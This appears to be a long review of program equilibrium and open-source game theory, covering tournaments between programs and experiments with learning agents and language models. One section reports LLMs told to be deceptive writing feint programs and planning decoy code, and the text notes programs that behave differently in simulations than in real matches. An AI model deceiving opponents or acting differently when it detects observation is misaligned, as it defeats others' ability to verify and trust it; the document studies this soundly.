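*Probabilistic Payor Lemma* shows that the same six lines work if □ means "has a probability above the threshold". Only line 2 needs a new justification. Line 1 is a proved implication, so its conclusion is at least as probable as x and is above the threshold whenever x is.

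The proof assumes only that anything provable has probability 1 and that if A provably implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. The post's author was not satisfied that these assumptions are reasonable. They are trivially consistent, because one could give every statement probability 1, including the false ones. A useful system would also have to give disprovable statements probability 0 and obey the usual rule for adding probabilities. The post leaves open whether all these conditions can hold at once in a language that can express statements about its own probabilities, such as "this sentence has a probability below one half". The author conjectures that some form of the lemma holds in many such systems.

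*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* (2023) went further and argued that a version of the lemma holds in an existing probabilistic logic, and that group cooperation follows. Its author later added a note that called the framing "somewhat confused" but stood by some of the intuitions. The reference entry *Payor’s Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic version as a possibility.

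Even a fully satisfactory lemma would leave work to do, because Critch's strategy assumes that everybody already agrees on what counts as cooperation. *comparing payor and loeb* looks for a general procedure for choosing good outcomes in unfamiliar games, but doesn't find one for the probabilistic case.

### The cost of simulation

Unlike a naive proof search, the ε-grounded FairBot is cheap to run. Two copies with ε = 1/3 need two simulations each on average. A smaller ε makes the program slower but harder to exploit:

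| ε | Average simulations against a copy | DefectBot's payoff against it | Its payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

Filan pointed out that the proof-based approach has no such trade-off, since proving that two programs cooperate takes the same time however strict one wants to be. Oesterheld agreed that a long chain of simulations in which nothing happens is somewhat wasteful. He suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip to the end of the chain. The compiler would then be finding a simple proof, but only of one specific kind.

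Running time grows faster with more players. The programs that reconstruct whole histories finish with probability one, but if at least two of them use an ε below 1/2, their average running time is infinite, because the number of simulations multiplies at every level. Most of these simulations are duplicates, and Cooper and colleagues show that if the programs store and reuse each result, the average running time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, as long as the strategies themselves are quick to compute.

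A program that simulates its opponent also has to do the opponent's computation. An ε-grounded FairBot that meets DupocBot has to run DupocBot's entire proof search, unless the ε instruction applies first. The practical advantage of simulation therefore depends on the opponent being quick to run.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to avoid long chains. The first idea was to run the opponent once against CooperateBot and cooperate if it cooperated. An opponent can defeat this test by cooperating only with programs that never look at their opponent. The second idea was to edit the opponent's code so that every simulation of the tester returns "cooperate", then check whether the edited program could still defect. This works against the ε-grounded FairBot, but the tester doesn't cooperate with a copy of itself, because the copy contains no simulation to replace.

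The post also describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second, copies its move if the simulation finishes, and defects if it doesn't. Against an ε-grounded FairBot with a small ε, the chain of simulations may take longer than a second, in which case BudgetBot defects against a program that would have cooperated. One reader suggested giving each program a fixed allowance of computing steps, part of which it could pass on to the programs it simulates. But a program that could see its remaining allowance might be able to tell a simulation from the real match, and could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the match.

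## Tournaments between programs that people wrote

The ε-grounded FairBot may have first appeared in a forum comment. In 2013, five years before Oesterheld's paper, a user called solipsist described the same rule and called it "MimicBot". The comment was part of the discussion before a tournament on the online forum LessWrong, for which Alex Mennen had invited people to submit programs that could read each other's code.

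Tournaments test how a program does against strangers' programs, including bad ones, while the theorems establish which programs are stable once every player has submitted a suitable one.

### The 2013 tournament

Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a programming language whose programs are lists that other programs can easily take apart. Every program played one round against every other program, with the opponent's source code as its input, and had ten seconds to choose a move. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as if it had faced a defector. Mennen chose this rule so that nobody would gain by crashing or by making an opponent crash. The prize was half a bitcoin, worth about $50 at the time.

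The tournament had 21 entries. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Margaret Sy won with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random whether to cooperate or defect. Sy's defected 80% of the time, and the other two defected 50% of the time.

That result owed a lot to luck. Three people had submitted identical CooperateBots, which scored 24, 26 and 28. Sy's program cooperated only once in its 20 matches, though it would cooperate four times on average. It would cooperate at most once in only about 7% of tournaments.

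Another participant then ran the whole tournament 100 more times and posted the average scores in the comments. The order changed:

| Entrant | What the program did | Official score | Average of 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Defected slowly, except against CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Imitated opponents that passed a test | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
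| BloodyShrimp | Imitated opponents, with a trap for other imitators | 34 | 34.37 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random with even odds | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random with even odds | 38 | 32.03 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 each |

The repeats remove most of the luck, as the CooperateBots' nearly equal averages show. The result is still no more encouraging for the theory, because the three programs with the best averages all defected against most of their opponents.

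### How the entries worked

Quinn's program cooperated with CooperateBots, which Quinn hoped would fool opponents that chose their move by checking how a program treats CooperateBot. Against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that simulated it twice would need 18 seconds and run out of time, as an entry by HonoreDB did. If both programs defected, each got 1 point. If the opponent timed out, Quinn still got 1 but the opponent got 0.

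The delay would be pointless in a real prisoner's dilemma, where the players care only about their own payoffs, but in a tournament a player gains when a rival loses a point. Several participants complained that a prize for first place had changed the game in this way. The prize also rewarded risk, because with only one run, a program whose score varies a lot has a better chance of coming first than a steadier program with the same average.

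selbram's program was a MimicBot with an extra check. It tested whether the opponent could reproduce its own code, as a program must in order to simulate a match against itself, and defected if it couldn't. The test was meant to weed out CooperateBots, random programs and others that didn't simulate their opponents in any meaningful way. selbram had expected far more MimicBots and a lot of mutual cooperation. In the official run, the program defected in every match, so the runner-up in the repeats was more or less DefectBot.

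BloodyShrimp's trap exploited a way other entrants were likely to avoid endless simulation. Nate Soares, who entered NateBot, had published advice on writing imitators that stop after a fixed number of levels. Some of these would simulate their opponent playing against a cut-down copy of themselves. BloodyShrimp's program recorded the length of its opponent's code and defected if the length changed. The trap worked, but mostly against programs simpler than its intended targets.

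The entry closest in spirit to PrudentBot, written by nshepperd, failed because of a bug and scored 25. nshepperd had planned for it to cooperate with opponents that would cooperate back and that defected against DefectBot, but dropped the second condition and used simulation instead of proofs. The program contained its own version of Scheme's command for running code, which didn't match the standard one, so it crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that also ran simulations.

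Random programs caused trouble for all the simulators. A program that flips a coin may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the match, or happen to make the moves that a simulator counts as reciprocity. The simulators could have run each opponent several times or checked its code for the word "random", but most of their programmers hadn't expected so many random entries. At least seven of the 21 programs, four random ones and three CooperateBots, ignored the opponent. A commenter posting as Zvi concluded that the people who tried hardest had focused on outwitting each other and neglected the simple programs that made up much of the field.

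None of this contradicts the theorems, but they don't solve the entrants' problem, which was choosing what to submit when nobody else had submitted the matching program. Mennen was disappointed with the results and doubted that another tournament would go better unless the rules changed.

### A repeated game with simulation

In 2014 another LessWrong user, tetronian, ran a tournament in which each match lasted 100 rounds, with the payoffs used here (5, 3, 1 and 0). Programs couldn't read each other's code, but they could simulate an opponent with any history of moves. After every program had played every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out. This repeated until one program was left or the remaining ones tied. There were 11 entries, and tetronian ran the whole tournament 1,000 times.

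CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place. In 963 of the 1,000 runs, they shared the win with a third program, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot. All three simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, cooperated if it would, and generally defected if it wouldn't. DavidMonRoBot also kept its simulations short so that other programs could simulate it without running out of time. This is a small practical example of the incentive to write code that others can check, which Critch and colleagues predicted.

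Simulation helps with a familiar weakness of repeated games. If both players know which round is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, and the threat that supported cooperation in earlier rounds starts to unravel. One entrant described a strategy that punishes such defections in advance:

1. If either player has ever defected, defect.
2. In round 98, simulate what the opponent would do in rounds 99 and 100 if both players cooperated until then. If it would defect in either round, or the simulation doesn't finish in time, defect.
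3. Otherwise, cooperate.

An opponent that always cooperates gets 300 points. If it defects in round 98, it gets 5 points and then at most 1 in each of the last two rounds, for a total of at most 7 instead of the 9 it would get by cooperating. If it plans to defect later, the simulation shows this and the strategy starts punishing it in round 98. Two copies of the strategy can simulate each other safely because each simulation concerns a later round, so the simulations end when no rounds are left.

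The prize changed incentives here too. A program called TatForTit won 32 of the runs outright, partly by defecting against CheeseBot in round 98. The defection lowered TatForTit's score from 300 to 298 and CheeseBot's from 300 to 293, which was enough to eliminate CheeseBot.

The tournament provides little evidence about the effect of source-code access, because repetition already makes cooperation possible. DavidMonRoBot's author thought that plain tit for tat would have done about as well against the same entrants.

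### Programs of 240 characters

Isaac King later organised a contest that kept the repeated matches but again let programs read their opponents' code. He ran it on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on the answers to questions. Under the rules in Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, entrants wrote JavaScript programs of up to 240 characters, which could also run their opponents' code. Each match lasted a random number of rounds from 1 to 100, and programs had one second per move. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, averaged over the rounds of each match.

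King received 62 submissions and disqualified 20 of them. Some never arrived or interfered with the tournament's own variables, and many contained syntax errors. That left 42, which also played against themselves. If all of them had always cooperated, each would have scored 84:

| Place | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multicore's simulator | 85 |
| 2 | Benjamin Cosman's list of prepared responses | 80 |
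| 3 | Daniel Filan's program | 76 |
| 10 | Tit for tat | 66 |
| 26 | DefectBot | 57 |
| 42 | CooperateBot | 42 |

Multicore's program simulated its opponent to check whether it would cooperate in the current round, whether it would defect in the next round if Multicore's program defected, and whether it would defect in the round after that if Multicore's program defected again. If all three were true, Multicore's program played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. It therefore cooperated with programs that reciprocated, and it defected against both CooperateBot and DefectBot, as PrudentBot does. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, it simulated the opponent playing against tit for tat instead of against Multicore's program.

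It also had to hide that it was simulating. King had given entrants a function for running other programs, but it differed slightly from the code that ran the real matches, so a program could detect which one was running it. One entrant used this to write a program that shut down the tournament whenever it detected a simulation, so that King would disqualify whoever had simulated it. Multicore fit a copy of King's real code into the 240 characters, which made the simulation look like a match.

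Luck affected the result less than in 2013. Multicore's program still came first when Multicore averaged the results of 100 repeats. Some of the points came from "shills", programs that cooperated only with particular opponents. A user called roma submitted three that favoured Multicore's program, without Multicore's involvement. Roma had worked out that it was easier to profit by betting on a good program and helping it than by writing one. Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without the shills. Filan had no shills, and realised only afterwards that using them was the way to make money.

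In the rules for a sequel, also on Manifold, King tried to close these loopholes. Entrants would submit their programs privately in three rounds, the programs would run in isolation from each other, and King asked people not to collude. The isolation made simulation much slower. One entrant found that simulating even simple opponents regularly timed out after 200 milliseconds.

### Keywords instead of proofs

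No entrant in these contests seems to have used proof search. Before the 2013 deadline, one participant pointed out that a program using Löbian cooperation would have to contain a theorem prover and prove things about the opponent's prover within ten seconds. The participant also suggested a separate contest for modal agents, using the solver that Barasz and Herreshoff had written. The four longest entries in 2013 used simulation. The 2014 programs were not given any code to prove things about, and a 240-character program has no room for a prover.

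A few people tried to analyse code without running it. One participant in the 2013 discussions, Sniffnoy, began writing a program that would estimate the probability that its move could affect the opponent's, and cooperate if this was at least one half. Sniffnoy never finished it, partly because Scheme offers so many ways to write the same thing, and later decided that the question didn't make sense in general. On Manifold, a program by DaemonicSigil that analysed its opponents' code came fifth in the repeats.

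Searching an opponent's code for particular words was much easier. One 2013 entry, which came last, cooperated with selbram's program because that program contained the word "quine". It would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot, because DefectBot's code contained none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". Oesterheld told Filan that programs like this were "not really tracking" the strategic situation, since a program can contain the right word and defect anyway.

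Filan took a kinder view of such tricks, based on the Manifold contest. Many entrants there had their programs look for a string of code that would by itself mean cooperation. Filan admitted that this doesn't quite make sense if one thinks about it hard, but he thought a simple text check was better than nothing when programs had so little room and computing time. The scores partly support him, because the three programs just behind Multicore's in the repeats all used prepared responses to particular opponents, which was possible because most entries were public before the deadline.

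After the 2013 tournament, Richard Kennaway proposed a contest closer to the theory, in which entrants would submit proofs about their own programs along with the code. The tournament software would check the proofs, so opposing programs could rely on them without having to find proofs themselves. In *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a contest announced in November 2025, entrants submit a few paragraphs of ordinary language instead of code to describe their strategies, and all the other players can read them.

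## Experiments in which learning agents and language models read each other's programs

The entrants in these contests chose their own strategies, and many knew the theory. Learning agents would provide stronger evidence of transfer if they arrived at conditional cooperation by themselves. The first experiment to look for this used agents with only four adjustable numbers, and later ones used language models that read and write code.

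### Can an agent learn to be FairBot?

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, had two agents play a one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0 over and over, adjusting their policies after each round. The agents didn't read code. Each could predict how the other would play against it, and its policy consisted of four probabilities:

- how often it bases its move on a prediction of the opponent's move
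- how often it cooperates when it makes no prediction
- how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation
- how often it cooperates after predicting defection

The first probability could be at most 1−ε, with ε = 0.001, so that a chain of predictions about predictions always ends. The ε-grounded FairBot is one of the possible policies, and the experiment tested whether the agents would find a similar policy.

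Every pair of ordinary learners ended up defecting. These learners adjusted their probabilities in whatever direction would raise their own payoff if the opponent stayed the same. Hutter then tried an existing algorithm, "learning with opponent-learning awareness" (LOLA), in which an agent also works out how a change in its own policy would affect what its opponent learns next. After 1,000 adjustments, the higher-scoring agent in each pair averaged 29.19 and the other 28.74, close to the payoff of 30 for mutual cooperation.

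The result depended on how large a learning step each agent expected its opponent to take. Cooperation was almost guaranteed when the agents assumed steps about three times as large as the real ones. When they assumed very small steps, they behaved like ordinary learners and defected.

The policies the two agents learned resemble the ε-grounded FairBot but do not match it. Both agents nearly always cooperated after predicting cooperation. The agent with the higher payoff often defected when it made no prediction, while the other was more forgiving and acted without a prediction more often. Their payoffs also kept fluctuating, which Hutter takes as a sign that each was still trying to exploit the other.

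### Why ordinary learners drift into defection

Hutter also started ordinary learners close to the ε-grounded FairBot to see whether they would at least stay there. Cooperation began to break down after a few hundred adjustments, because copying an opponent who occasionally makes mistakes lowers a learner's payoff.

Suppose Column's program follows the ε-grounded rule 99% of the time and picks a move at random the other 1%. If Row's program is an exact ε-grounded FairBot, the two programs copy each other's mistakes along a chain that averages about 166 predictions. Each cooperates only about 58% of the time, and with Hutter's payoffs Row averages about 21.6. If Row's program always cooperates instead, it doesn't pass any mistakes back, and Row averages about 29.9.

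Row's agent therefore learns to cooperate unconditionally. That gives Column's agent a reason to defect, and soon both are defecting. A LOLA agent anticipates that Column's agent will start to exploit it, so it stays conditional. (The example also shows a drawback of a very small ε. It protects the program against DefectBot, but makes cooperation fragile if either program is slightly unreliable.)

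LOLA needs more transparency than the program game provides. To predict what its opponent will learn, a LOLA agent has to know the opponent's current policy and payoffs and guess how fast the opponent learns. Hutter also made FairBot easy to find by giving the agents a built-in ability to predict each other and only four numbers to adjust.

### A game with two equilibria

The agents did much worse at chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Hutter used the same payoffs, with swerving in place of cooperating, except that both drivers get −30 if neither swerves. The game has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers to be the one who goes straight.

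Two ordinary learners settled into one of these equilibria, and small differences in their starting points decided which. LOLA agents used their predictions of each other's learning to try to make each other yield. When one assumed that its opponent took learning steps of size 3 and the other assumed steps of size 1, the first averaged 33.0 and the second 9.8. In a simplified version of the algorithm with large assumed steps, each agent expected the other to give way, which could end with both going straight. Here, greater transparency worsened the recurring problem of choosing among equilibria.

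*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) summarises Hutter's paper as showing that transparent learning agents "do not converge to cooperative equilibria". That is true of the ordinary learners but the opposite of Hutter's main result for the prisoner's dilemma. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) more accurately describes learning to cooperate under full transparency as "challenging", and tries to avoid the difficulty by showing agents only how similar they are.

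### Can language models tell what a strategy will do?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's own experiments gave the agents much more freedom. Each player was a language model that wrote a Python program, and the programs could read each other's code.

They first tested whether models can understand such programs. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 strategies from a public library for the iterated (repeated) prisoner's dilemma. The model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each program to get the right answer.

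A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name instead of working out what the code does. The researchers therefore made a second version without comments or informative class names, and a third in which random strings replaced nearly all the names in the code.

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | Nearly all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
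| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering immediately | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models evidently followed the logic of the code, since scrambling the names lowered their scores by only a few points. They were less accurate on the 85 strategies that involve chance. All of these models are much less capable than current ones, which would presumably do better.

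CliqueBot lacks this kind of robustness. But the SPARC question is easier than the one a player must answer in the program game. CooperateBot and tit for tat both cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates, so the right answer is "yes" for both. A player deciding whether to defect needs to know how each program responds to an opponent that defects, which is where the two differ.

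### Selfish, cooperative and deceptive programmers

In the main experiment, both players were copies of Kimi-K2, an open-weight language model. They played ten "meta-rounds", each of which went as follows:

1. The model read the opponent's program from the previous meta-round and the record of play so far.
2. It described a strategy in words and then wrote a Python program to carry it out.
3. The two programs played a match, during which each could read the other's current code.

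Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told every model to maximise its score, but gave it one of three attitudes. The selfish models were otherwise told only to be strategic and defend themselves. The cooperative models were told to avoid deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could also defend themselves. The deceptive models could mislead the opponent, including through the way they wrote their code. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

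One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid and pick up coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but loses 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour. Good strategies for the prisoner's dilemma are well known and would have been in the models' training data, whereas the Coin Game requires the models to work out more for themselves.

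In general, all three kinds of model scored highest against cooperative opponents. The selfish and deceptive models exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately. Permission to deceive didn't help much, since the deceptive models did not do substantially better than their opponents.

The instructions had a clearer effect on the code. GPT-4o, another language model, compared each program with the opponent's previous one and labelled the new program's purpose. Cooperative models mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, while deceptive models wrote programs to exploit the opponent most often. Only the deceptive models used feints (programs designed to mislead) with any frequency.

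### The programs stopped reading each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how information from the opponent's code flowed through each program and into its decisions. The finding most relevant to transfer is that, in both games, the programs used this information most in the first meta-round and much less after that.

The models still responded to their opponents, as GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the later strategies as independent of the opponent's previous program. In the first meta-round, a model had no earlier program to read, so it could respond to the opponent's code only by writing a program that would read it during the match. From the second meta-round on, the model could read the opponent's previous program and write its response in advance.

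A program by one of the deceptive models shows the difference. The model was playing the Coin Game against a selfish model, and had noticed that the opponent's last program always followed a simple greedy rule. Its new program contained a copy of that rule, used it to predict the opponent's reply to each possible move, and chose the move with the best result. The program never looked at the opponent's current code, although it had access to it, so it would have predicted the wrong replies if the opponent had changed its rule.

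(The model's written plan also called for a decoy function and comments describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program has neither, and its look-ahead is easy to spot.)

In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler over time. Variants of tit for tat were nearly as good as anything else and hard to exploit, so the models dropped the code that analysed the opponent's program and relied on the opponent's past moves instead.

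Program equilibrium depends on programs reading each other during the match. If Column finds out only after the match that Row has switched to a program that defects, Row gains in that match and Column can punish Row only in the next one, as in an ordinary repeated game.

These players had two kinds of repetition, ten moves within each match and ten meta-rounds, so they didn't need program equilibrium to cooperate, and they mostly seem not to have used it. This suggests that agents with a choice will prefer watching an opponent's moves, which takes a few lines of code, to analysing its program. The result doesn't count against the theorems, which concern a single round with no past moves.

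Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report a comparison with the opponent's code hidden, so it is hard to say how much seeing it contributed. They also note that published discussions of strategy in the training data may have influenced the models, and that they did not use formal verification, so the programs could not prove anything about each other.

### Which populations survive

The researchers next simulated a population in which successful attitudes became more common, to see which of the three would spread. They based the simulation on the average payoff they measured for each pairing.

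In the Coin Game, the selfish type took over from every mixed starting point. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation survived in the prisoner's dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write, whereas a strategy for the Coin Game must also handle positions and movement.

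They describe the stable populations as approximate program equilibria, but this stability is much weaker than Tennenholtz's definition requires. That definition covers switches to any other program, whereas the simulation allowed switches only among three sets of instructions, all given to the same model. A population could be stable in the simulation and still be easy to exploit with a program that Kimi-K2 never wrote.

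### Comparing code without demanding an exact match

An appendix to the same paper comes closer to the original problem, in which two authors haven't agreed on a program's text. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 separately wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar opponents, which they identified by keyword searches and other simple checks on the opponent's code. Ten pairs of programs each played 20 rounds.

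The programs cooperated in 342 of 400 moves (85.5%). After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Nearly all the defections therefore came in the opening round or after a program had already defected, which suggests that the main difficulty was getting cooperation started.

Two CliqueBots that differed this much would have defected in every round. But the instructions encouraged the models to cooperate at first and to fall back on a strategy such as tit for tat if the code analysis was inconclusive. The programs played only against others written to the same instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have defected against DefectBot because of its code or only after it had defected against them.

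### Models that write replies to code

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* also uses a language model to read the programs, an idea its authors say Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had first. Two agents take turns. On each turn, o4-mini reads the other agent's current program, writes a program in response, and revises it using error messages and the payoffs from test matches.

The procedure worked quickly in three coordination games. In one of them, both players score 11 with the best combination of moves and lose 30 each with some mismatches. The agents found the best combination almost immediately. They were much less consistent at a grid task where two agents have to collect food together. Both players wanted the same outcome in all of these tests, so neither was tempted to defect. The finished programs don't take the opponent's code as input, so they couldn't respond if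 it changed.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) similarly puts the opponents' source code into a model's prompt and asks for the best response. *RevengeBench* (2026) includes the comparison that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment lacks. A model repeatedly rewrites its strategy against an opponent, with access to the opponent's code, a reconstruction of it, or neither. The opponent is a fixed program that doesn't read the model's code, so the comparison can measure how much access to code helps a player beat an opponent, but not whether mutual access helps two players cooperate.

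### A one-round game in ordinary language

The best test so far of conditional cooperation without repetition is *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, the contest in which players submit strategies written in plain language instead of code. Michael Glass published results from it in August 2026. He argues that a sensible entrant in a modern program tournament would write a program that uses an AI model to analyse the opponent's code. The program's choice would then depend on the model's description of the opponent, so the players might as well exchange descriptions.

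One player, the dictator, has 60 units of money and either shares it equally or takes it all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each pair of strategies meets twice, once with each as dictator, and an extra unit is worth less to a player who already has many. Over the two meetings, a player gets about:

| | Opponent shares | Opponent takes |
|---|---|---|
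| Player shares | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Player takes | 7.5 | 4.1 |

These payoffs make the pair of meetings a prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6 bases its decisions on the strategies alone, so a player can't punish anyone for a past move.

Glass reports a tournament among nine strategies. The winner, Mirror, shares if and only if the other strategy would share with it. This is FairBot's rule in English, without the proof. Mirror scored 59.06, compared with 48.08 for the strategy that always shares and 40.43 for the one that always takes. It shared with every strategy except the one that always takes.

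A strategy called Cooperation coalition came second with 59.01. Like PrudentBot, it takes from unconditional sharers, and it also takes from others that are too generous to defectors, so it profited from four strategies that shared with it. It lost first place because of Chivalry, a strategy that treats each opponent as that opponent would treat an unconditional sharer and therefore took from Cooperation coalition. This is a small example of Oesterheld's warning that exploiting a CooperateBot might provoke another program.

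When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule allows either both to share or both to take. FairBot cooperates with its copy because of Löb's theorem, but here the language model simply chose sharing. Glass describes this as a disposition of the arena rather than a property of the strategy. The disposition seems to be common. When Glass had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judge the same 81 decisions, they agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of them, respectively, and neither disagreed about Mirror's match with itself.

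The main danger is now misreading another player's strategy instead of failing to find a proof about it. A player gains about five times as much from being shared with as the dictator gives up by sharing, so it loses far more if others misjudge its strategy than if it misjudges theirs. Players therefore have a strong incentive to write clearly, as Critch and colleagues expected of programs that have to prove things about each other.

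The tournament shows that Mirror's rule works when a language model applies it, but the model didn't invent the rule or stand to gain from it. A single model interpreted both sides' strategies in every match, so no two readers could disagree about what a text meant. If each player used its own model, one model might predict sharing while the other predicted taking, and a player would have a reason to write text that misleads the other's model.

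### Players that could write proofs

Proofs would reduce this dependence on judgment. Claude-based agents used by Duclaux and colleagues have already written such proofs, but outside the game and about programs that people had defined.

Nobody seems to have run a one-round game in which language models submit programs together with proofs about them, as in the contest that Richard Kennaway proposed. Duclaux and colleagues mention another possibility, using the proof checker's verdicts as rewards to train agents that write proofs.

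## Theory and experiments when agents see only part of each other

The players in these experiments could read the opponent's complete program or strategy, but companies that deploy AI agents seldom allow that. They may let outsiders question a model but keep its weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does) private, or they may reveal only which company built it.

Even with access to the weights, nobody can read a large neural network the way a programmer reads CliqueBot, and a second network would struggle too. If two networks must read each other, the smaller one has to take an input at least as large as itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, by Oesterheld and co-authors, points out that most successful networks are far larger than their inputs, and it replaces the opponent's code with a single number.

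### One number in place of the code

In this version of the game, each player submits a policy, a rule for choosing a move after seeing one number that measures how different the two policies are. A trusted third party might supply the number, or the agents might notice that their designers used the same code base.

The paper's main example is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each policy is a threshold, and it cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, which is drawn separately for each policy. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate.

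Suppose Row now lowers its threshold to 0.9, hoping to defect occasionally:

1. The gap between the thresholds is now 0.1.
2. Row's policy defects when the noise is above 0.8, which happens 20% of the time.
3. Column's policy still has a threshold of 1, so it defects when the noise is above 0.9, which happens 10% of the time.
4. Row gains 1 point each time its own policy defects and loses 3 points each time Column's does. Its average falls from 3 to 2.9.

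Row can't defect more without looking different, and Column's policy defects against policies that look different. But if the temptation payoff were 5 instead of 4, Row would average 3.08 after the same change, and mutual cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium with this kind of noise.

The paper's main theorem is another folk theorem. Any combination of strategies that gives each player at least their threat point is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. The measure needs only two values, 0 if both players submitted the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. Each policy plays its agreed strategy when it receives 0 and punishes when it receives 1.

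This works like CliqueBot, except that whoever supplies the number now makes the comparison. It allows the same lopsided deals, such as one in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates two-thirds of the time. But the measure that supports this deal is strange, because it counts two policies that behave differently as alike and two copies of Row's policy as different.

A second theorem rules such measures out. It assumes that the measure treats the players symmetrically, that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than a copy of that policy does, and that a player can always look as different as possible while playing any strategy. The game must also be symmetric, and each player's move must add a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. Under these assumptions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff, roughly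 because a player getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other player's policy.

Choosing among the possible deals is therefore easier when agents see less than each other's full code, but the problem remains. In the threshold example, any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, and a shared threshold of 0.3 produces cooperation only 30% of the time.

### Teaching networks to cooperate with their copies

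The paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, also tested whether neural networks could learn such policies. The experiment is now old by the field's standards, and its players were networks trained from random weights on one artificial game.

Cooperating in that game took skill as well as a choice to cooperate. One complicated mathematical function represented full cooperation and another full defection, and a network could produce anything in between. Each player scored −1 under full mutual cooperation and −5 under full mutual defection. Each network also received a noisy measure of how far apart the two networks' outputs were.

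The networks took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network benefits from cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does the same, and a random network doesn't.

The researchers then added a preparatory stage in which each network practised separately against exact copies of itself and against random networks. This taught it to cooperate when the reported difference was low and to defect as that difference rose. Of 28 runs with this preparation, 26 reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff was about −2.77, slightly nearer to full cooperation than to full defection. The two players' payoffs typically differed by only about 0.04, in line with the second theorem.

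So conditional cooperation can survive among learners that pursue only their own payoffs, but here the researchers had to instil it first in a preparatory stage. The networks cooperated almost fully after that stage, then quickly unlearned some of this cooperation once they started adjusting to each other. A network that can tell its copy from a random network might still fail to recognise a skilled opponent that defects.

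### Telling language models how similar they are

A language model already has some idea of what "similar" means, so researchers can tell it how similar its opponent is. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* with nine models in a one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each model to maximise its own points. They also told it that the other agent's decision-making was a given percentage similar to its own, that both agents were independently maximising their points, and that the other agent could see the same information. They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and collected ten answers at each level.

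When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. Any cooperation above that level must therefore be a response to the prompt, so these models weren't just CooperateBots.

Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 switched abruptly, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 changed over several levels. (Qwen 3.5 was the sixth.) The other three behaved differently:

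- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, including 100%.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of cases, and went back to always defecting above that.
- GPT-4o mixed the two moves at every level and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose.

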